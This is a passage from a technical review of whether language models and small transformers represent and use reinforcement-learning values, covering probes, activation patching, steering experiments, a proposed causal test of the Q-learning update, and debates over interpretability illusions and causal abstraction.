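The value signal seems to exist before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in the original Qwen-2.5-7B and in two versions trained with reinforcement learning. Each pair of sets shared about 45% of its neurons, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

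Researchers at New York University, working with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *How's it going*, they trained language models to navigate mazes in which one neutral emoji brought reward and another brought punishment. They then extracted a direction from the activations that separated rewarded from punished choices. The same direction also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Steering the original model, which had no maze training, along this direction changed the sentiment of its text and how confident it sounded. Reinforcement training therefore appears to use an existing signal for how well things are going. This signal could serve as a value, but the experiment did not test whether the model updates it from the experience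 in its prompt.

### Why a TD-trained probe does not show TD learning

Xu and colleagues trained their value probe with TD learning, which makes the results look closer to Q-learning than they are. At each token, the probe's error is

γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V is the probe's output and γ is 0.99999. At the end of the answer, the error is the reward minus V. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make these errors smaller. The language model stays frozen, so all the bootstrapping happens in the probe.

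One could instead train the probe directly on whether each answer turned out to be correct. It would estimate the same quantity, though TD learning may need less data. One could also use TD learning to train a probe whose only inputs were the length of the question and the number of tokens written so far. This probe would predict success to some extent, even though neither input is produced by TD learning. Conversely, the 30-layer transformers described earlier learned to bootstrap in their forward pass even when their training targets involved no bootstrapping. The algorithm used to train a network or a probe is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm runs inside a model.

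The same distinction applies to what Xu and colleagues call "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. They estimated the model's probability of success after each paragraph of its reasoning by sampling many continuations, and trained a second probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, averaged over the layers, was 0.28 for changes larger than 0.3 and 0.15 for all changes larger than 0.1. In their examples, one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake.

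Such a change has the form of a TD error. If the estimated probability of success is 0.4 before a paragraph and 0.7 after it, the TD error is about 0.3. But the estimate rose because the model had moved to a better state. A Q-learner would use the 0.3 to raise its stored value for the earlier state and action, so that value would be higher the next time they came up. Xu and colleagues did not test for any update like this.

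The signal is still useful. Models wrote four versions of each paragraph, and a search program kept the one that the second probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program kept a version at random. Because the search program made the choice, the improvement is not evidence that the model itself uses the signal to choose its words.

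### The value of a possible next token

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, looked for something close to Q-values, which compare actions within one state. They stopped reasoning models partway through mathematics problems, at points where the next token was uncertain. For each token with a probability of at least 1%, they sampled 128 continuations and counted how many reached the correct answer.

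The resulting share is that token's Q-value with γ = 1, if the model continues writing as it normally would. Unlike the Q-learning target, it contains no maximum over later choices. Yang and colleagues subtracted the average Q-value of all candidate tokens at the same point, so that a probe couldn't score well by recognising easy problems. The main dataset covers 500 problems and 2,715 candidates. On average, the best and worst candidates at a point differed by only 7.3 percentage points.

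Linear probes were fitted to a small number of activations at the candidate token, taken before the model had written anything after it. The table gives the AUC for choosing the better of two candidates whose values differ by at least 8 points.

| Model | Best probe | Probe on the token's identity | Model's own probability for the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 55.1% | 48.2% |
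| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 52.6% | 50.9% |

The models' preferences among these tokens hardly predicted which one was better, so the probes found information that the next-token probabilities don't show. But the scores are only moderately above chance and come from the best of many attempts. For Qwen3-1.7B, Yang and colleagues tried 224 combinations of layer and number of inputs for each type of activation. Probes trained on shuffled values scored about 50%, but the researchers ran this control on only four of the best combinations, so it doesn't show how high the best of 224 would score by chance.

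Another test partly avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues kept the inputs they had already selected and fitted new probes at other points in the same solutions, where the next token was somewhat less uncertain. Two inputs from layer 17 gave an AUC of 57% to 61%, depending on how the two were combined, while ranking the tokens by probability gave 55%. The inputs from layer 9, which had the table's best score for this model, gave 48% to 53%.

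They also used a probe to choose tokens as Qwen3-1.7B worked on 100 new problems, with up to 64 choices per solution. The share of correct continuations rose from 50.2% to 54.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.6 to 8.3 points), while choosing at random among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%. This supports the claim that the activations contain some information about the value of different actions. As in the search by Xu and colleagues, the probe made the choices, and the prompt contained no earlier attempts from which the model could learn those values.

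### What an update would look like

A test for updating needs the same state to come up again after new experience. The two-step task provides this, particularly the variant in which the rewards change. Suppose a learner values going right at the start at 4 and the best choice in the orange state at 5. It goes right, makes that choice, and unexpectedly receives 9 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, single-step Q-learning raises the value in the orange state to 5.4. The value of going right at the start stays at 4 until the learner goes right again, when it becomes

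4 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 5.4 − 4) ≈ 4.13

A planner would raise the starting value immediately, and so would a learner that credits the first choice with all the episode's points. One could decode the value of going right at the start of the next episode, and again after the next visit to the orange state. No change at the first measurement and a small rise at the second would be a distinctive sign of single-step Q-learning. Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama's activations at points suitable for this test, but they report correlations over whole runs, not individual updates. A Q-learner that replays recent transitions, like the one they fitted, would also raise the starting value early, so the test would need to treat it as a separate candidate.

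## Changing the activations to test whether the decoded values are used

A probe can find a value in a network's activations, but showing that the network uses the value requires an intervention. The usual method is activation patching, in which researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as if only the copied quantity had changed. Experiments on tasks related to Q-learning have given mixed results, and one of the clearest failures was on an arithmetic task.

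### Decodable steps that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a known formula so that they could look for each of its steps. Their transformer received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to give the digit that N has at that position in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, N/B^D is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15 mod 16 = 15. For D = 2, N/B^D is 0.996, which rounds down to 0, so the answer is 0.

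Three ten-layer transformers were trained on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They gave the right answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base not in the training data. Linear probes at the token for D recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient, so simple correlations with the input do not explain the probes' success. These results suggested that the transformers were working through the formula step by step.

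The one warning sign was that probes on the untrained networks also recovered some of these quantities, sometimes nearly as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect R² of 1.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the D token. They replaced the information that attention carries from the D token to these positions with that from a second run, the donor, and left the rest of the computation alone. If the D token passes on the quotient, a donor with a different N should change the answer. For example, a donor with N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1 has a quotient of 6.25, so patching from it into the run with N = 255 should change the answer from 15 to 6.

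| The donor differs only in | Network keeps its original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Although the quotient could be decoded from this token, the digit position was the only information the output positions read from it that affected the answer. The timing also supports this. The quotient was easiest to decode at layer 2, but blocking the route from layer 4 onwards left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in just the first two layers cut accuracy to 73%. In a separate search, Darade and Thorat found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. With only about a fifth of the candidate connections kept, the networks still got 93.4% of answers right.

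Darade and Thorat suggest that when a network contains a quotient that its output does not depend on, the quotient may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a computation that is useful at the output positions may also produce related quantities at other positions.

The experiment covers one task, and the patching tests one route. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the networks may still carry out the formula there. But the experiment shows how a similar mistake could happen with Q-learning, where a probe might find the bootstrapped value at the update token even if the network writes only the reward and a visit count to its memory.

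### Action values that do not settle the choice

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap for values much closer to Q-values. They studied three open language models acting as agents in a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the grid, they defined an action's value by how close it brought the agent to the goal, measured on the part of the map the agent had seen. In the shop, they estimated an action's value by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the final rewards.

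Linear probes picked the best action more often than the models did. In the grid, the probe picked the best action while the model picked a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states.

Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices by shifting the activations along the probe's direction, but this had little consistent effect. A method they call Natural Value Transport worked better. For the grid, they compared pairs of inputs that differed only in whether a cell was blocked, and fitted a linear map from the change in action values to the change in activations. Adding activation changes from this map moved the models' choices towards better actions, mainly in the later layers. Random changes of the same size and changes from a map fitted to shuffled pairs did not do so consistently. When they used the probe to choose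 the target action and the map to compute the edit, the weakest model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%.

A direction that works well for reading a value can work poorly for changing it. Suppose one activation holds v + n and another holds n, where v is the value and n is something unrelated. A probe recovers v by subtracting the second activation from the first. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 0.5 from the second, but a real increase of 1 in v would add 1 to the first and leave the second unchanged. If the rest of the network reads only the first activation, the probe's edit has half the intended effect, and it also disturbs n. So when steering along a probe direction fails, the network may not use the value, or the edit may not have changed the value correctly.

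These experiments examine how a model uses the values it has. They don't test whether a model learns values by updating them after each reward, and the grid values came from distances on a map.

### A memory that guides later choices

In another experiment, the network did use the information decoded by the probes. Anand and colleagues tested this with two interventions on their expert-prediction transformer, which carries a single context token of 64 numbers from round to round. Linear probes can decode each expert's record of mistakes from this token.

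The first intervention used two sequences, A and B, of 50 rounds each, with different best experts. It then continued sequence B with the context token from sequence A. On rounds where the two best experts disagreed, two separately trained transformers followed A's best expert 92% and 93% of the time, compared with 6% and 7% with B's own token. The swap made no difference to the version with discrete memory.

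Twenty rounds later, the transformers still followed A's best expert on 74% and 80% of these rounds. This fits a running total, in which 50 borrowed rounds outweigh 20 new ones. A learner that updated its estimates every round with a fixed learning rate of 0.2 would by then give the borrowed rounds a weight of only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

A swap replaces everything in the memory, so it can't show which part matters. Anand and colleagues therefore also shifted the context token along the probe direction that adds mistakes to one expert's record. They measured how often the next decision followed that expert when the expert disagreed with most of the others. The rate fell from 61% to 27%, while shifts of the same size in a random direction left it at 42–43%. The unsteered rate was therefore probably about 42%, with 61% and 27% at opposite ends of the range of shifts.

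This is good evidence that the transformer uses the decoded record of mistakes. But whether its algorithm is closer to weighted majority or to a Bayesian learner, it only needs to keep a count of mistakes, without bootstrapping.

Anand and colleagues report no swap or steering experiment for their Q-learning transformer. Demircan and colleagues suppressed features in Llama, which made its choices worse, but they did not check whether any value changed by the amount Q-learning requires. No one appears to have published a test that changes one term of the Q-learning update inside a transformer and measures the effect on the stored value.

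### A proposed test for the Q-learning update

Such a test is possible, and the Q-learning rule predicts its results exactly. What follows is a proposal, not an experiment that anyone has reported. Anand and colleagues' Q-learning transformer would be a good subject because its memory is in a known place and its teacher's settings are α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. With these numbers, the rule becomes

new Q(s,a) = 0.8 Q(s,a) + 0.2 r + 0.18 max Q(s',a')

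For the can-collecting robot, the current value is 0.5, the reward is 1, and the two actions available on a low battery are worth 1 (searching) and 2 (waiting). The new value is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.96. The researcher would raise one term at a time by 0.5 and measure the change in the new value. The table shows the predictions for Q-learning and three alternatives.

| Term raised by 0.5 | Q-learning | Myopic learner with α = 0.2 | Equal average over next actions | Plain average of rewards, after 10 visits |
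|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.045 |
| Best next value, from 2 to 2.5 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.045 | 0 |
| Current value | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.455 |
| Lower next value, from 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.045 | 0 |

Raising the reward tests only the learning rate. It can rule out a plain average, which gives each new reward less weight as visits accumulate, but the other learners in the table all respond the same way.

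If raising the best next value raises the stored value by 0.09, the network must have carried information from the next state's value into the value of the earlier action. This would rule out both learners that ignore the future.

If the researcher raises the stored current value by 0.5, Q-learning's TD error falls by 0.5 and its update by 0.10, so 0.40 of the increase remains after the update. This transformer only adds to its context tokens, so if it writes what it would have written anyway, the full 0.50 remains. The test would therefore reveal a memory that only accumulates writes, without taking the current value into account. This would be useful to know because the lengths of this network's writes stay roughly constant when Q-learning's updates should shrink.

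Raising the lower next-action value tests whether the network uses the maximum. Under Q-learning, the stored value should not change as the value of searching on a low battery rises from 1 to 2, because waiting is still at least as good. Beyond 2, each unit should add 0.18 to the stored value. If the network averaged the next-action values, the stored value would rise from the start. A soft maximum would make the change at 2 gradual. With a temperature of 0.2, raising the lower value from 1 to 1.5 would even reduce the stored value by about 0.006, because the inferior action would get more weight.

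SARSA makes the same predictions as Q-learning whenever the agent's next action is the best one, so the test needs steps where it is not. For example, if the robot goes on to search on a low battery, SARSA's stored value rises by 0.09 when the researcher raises the value of searching and by 0 when the researcher raises the value of waiting. Q-learning predicts the reverse. In Anand and colleagues' setup, however, the network writes to its memory before the next action appears in the input, so a more realistic alternative to Q-learning is the variant of SARSA that averages over the agent's possible next actions. If the agent acts randomly 20% of the time, this variant predicts a rise of 0.081 for the best next value and 0.009 for the other, which would be hard to tell from Q-learning. In episodes with fully random actions, it predicts 0.045 for both, which is clearly different from Q-learning.

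A model-based planner would update related values sooner than Q-learning. Suppose the researcher raises the value of waiting on a low battery, and the robot hasn't searched on a high battery since. Q-learning would leave the value of searching on a high battery unchanged until the robot next searches in that state, while a planner would raise it immediately. If searching on a high battery always drains it, and the edit changes the reward records the planner uses, the increase would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

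The test can allow for the possibility that the transformer learned a slightly different learning rate α or discount γ from its teacher's. Per unit of change, the stored value should respond by α to the reward, by 1 − α to the current value and by αγ to the best next value. The first two responses must add up to 1, and the third divided by the first gives γ. Suppose changing each of these inputs separately by 0.5 changed the stored value by 0.075, 0.425 and 0.06. The responses per unit would be 0.15, 0.85 and 0.12, which fit a Q-learner with α = 0.15 and γ = 0.8. If the stored value instead changed by 0.10 for the reward and 0.50 for the current value, no Q-learner would fit, because the responses per unit would be 0.2 and 1, which add up to 1.2.

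### How to make and measure the edits

The reward is the easiest term to change because it is part of the input. Changing the values in memory takes more care. Following Luo and colleagues, a researcher could base the edit on how the context tokens change when a value changes naturally. To measure this, the researcher could run the transformer on many pairs of histories that differ only in one earlier reward. If the reward for waiting on a low battery is 0.5 higher in one history, the teacher's value for that action is 0.10 higher. The average difference between the context tokens then shows how the network represents such an increase. The edit should leave the decoded values of all other entries unchanged.

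The researcher would fit the Q-table probe on separate episodes, then run the same step with and without the edit to the activations and compare the decoded Q-values. Because the two runs share a history, much of the probe's error should cancel out.

The robot's choices are a second measure that does not depend on the probe. Suppose that, on a high battery, waiting is worth 1.00 and searching is worth 0.96, so the robot prefers to wait. Raising the best next value by 0.5 lifts searching to 1.05 and should reverse the preference, while raising the lower next value by 0.5 should leave it unchanged.

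*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests this precise can work. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences generated by two interacting random processes. The ideal predictor keeps a belief about each process, which is a probability for each hidden state the process could be in. Linear probes recovered both sets of beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one process in the activations with the belief from another sequence, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the transformer should now predict.

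The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between the predictions expected if the edit had no effect and the calculated ones. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. This is much stronger evidence than a fall in performance, because damaging the network would be unlikely to produce the calculated probabilities. The same score would work for Q-learning. If the Q-learning rule predicts that an edit will raise the stored value by 0.09 and it rises by 0.08, the edit has closed 89% of the gap.

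Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer the transformer effectively for some of the processes they tried. So if the Q-learning test failed, the researcher would need to repeat it on the hand-built Q-learning network, where the right answer is known, before concluding that the trained network does something other than Q-learning.

### Unnatural activations

An edited activation may be unlike any that occurred in training, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. In Anand and colleagues' transformer, both Q-values and visit counts can be decoded from memory. Raising a value while leaving the count unchanged could create a combination that never occurs, such as a high value after a single visit with a low reward.

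Taking activations from real runs reduces this problem. Darade and Thorat used patching partly because blocking a route through a network can put it in an unnatural state. But mixing activations from two real runs can still produce an unnatural one. In the Q-learning test, small edits would help, as would matching the two runs by visit count and step number.

The predictions of no change also help rule out general damage to the network as an explanation. Raising the best next value and raising a lower one are edits of the same kind and size, so general damage should affect both. If the stored value rises by 0.09 in the first case and stays the same in the second, damage is an unlikely explanation. Luo and colleagues and Anand and colleagues both used random directions of the same size as a control, but this is a weaker test because most random directions may have little effect on the network.

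An edit of fixed size has less effect later in an episode because the context tokens grow and are rescaled, so the researcher would have to scale each edit by its effect on the decoded value. With that correction, Q-learning predicts the same +0.09 at step 20 and step 180.

### Directions that create a signal

A patch can also produce exactly the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

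y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and only h₃ carries the input's value to the output. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Now suppose the researcher patches from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch works perfectly, as it would if this direction stored the input, but it does so by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is normally inactive.

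Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave something to", where the right next word is "Mary". They searched for directions along which patching would make the model prefer the other name. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A score above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

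| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All hidden activations of one MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, yet patching a single direction within it removed 46.7% of that preference. This mismatch shows that the direction's apparent role is an illusion. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect also reduced the figure to 13.5%, which would not happen if the direction really carried the signal.

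At least three quarters of the dimensions in that MLP layer have no effect on the layer's output, so many directions in it could be misleading. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem, and the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same check. Context tokens resemble the residual stream in this respect, but the checks would still be worthwhile. One check for the Q-learning test is to swap in a whole context token from a matched run with a higher best next value. This should raise the stored value at least as reliably as the single-direction edit.

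*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The three-unit network gives the objection to the definition some support, because Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden coordinates makes the misleading direction the faithful one, so the distinction is artificial there. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which is much less natural.

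The proposed test also avoids one source of the problem, because the researcher would choose the direction from natural changes in memory and fix it before looking at any effect on the update. In the GPT-2 experiment, an optimiser selected directions along which patching changed the output in the intended way.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Every test of this kind needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* offers a theory of such mappings to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the theory cannot prevent such stories if the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated.

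They prove that, under certain conditions, some mapping aligns any algorithm with any network that gives the right outputs. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output. The mapping must be reversible but can be as complicated as necessary.

Suppose a myopic network's activations preserve the whole history of states, actions and rewards, and the network is solving tasks on which it makes the same choices as Q-learning. A complicated mapping could calculate the bootstrapped value from this history and present it as one variable. When the researcher sets that variable to 0, the reverse mapping could select whatever activations make the network choose as a Q-learner with that value would. The intervention would succeed even though the mapping does the bootstrapping and the network never does.

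The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear mappings to align a simple algorithm for the "Mary and John" task with the Pythia language models. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But with a linear mapping, the largest model they tested came close to perfect alignment only after full training, and the alignment improved as the model got better at the task.

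One reply is to allow only linear mappings, but a network may store a value nonlinearly, and a linear test would then miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

Another reply is to require the mapping to work on new cases. The proof guarantees only that a mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The mapping might not be learnable from limited data or work on unseen inputs. But their trained mappings did work on held-out examples of the same kind, so an ordinary test set is not enough. For Q-learning, the change of tasks suggested earlier for probes would also work here, with the edits made in tasks where only the next state matters.

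The proposed test restricts the mapping to a linear one, which the researcher fits to stored values without using the results of any edit. The predictions of +0.10, +0.09, +0.40 and 0 would then involve no further fitting, so a match with the edit results could not come from fitting the mapping to them.

Even a complete success would not show which algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. Some of these alternatives are all forms of Q-learning. For example, a network that computes the TD error and one that takes a weighted average of the old value and the Bellman target both carry out Q-learning, and they respond identically to all four edits. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to find a direction that seems to encode the TD error and set the activation along it to 0. If the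 network uses the TD error to update the robot's stored value, that value would then stay at 0.5 whatever the reward and the next values were. If it uses the weighted average, the new value would still be 0.96, even though the TD error might also be decodable from its activations.
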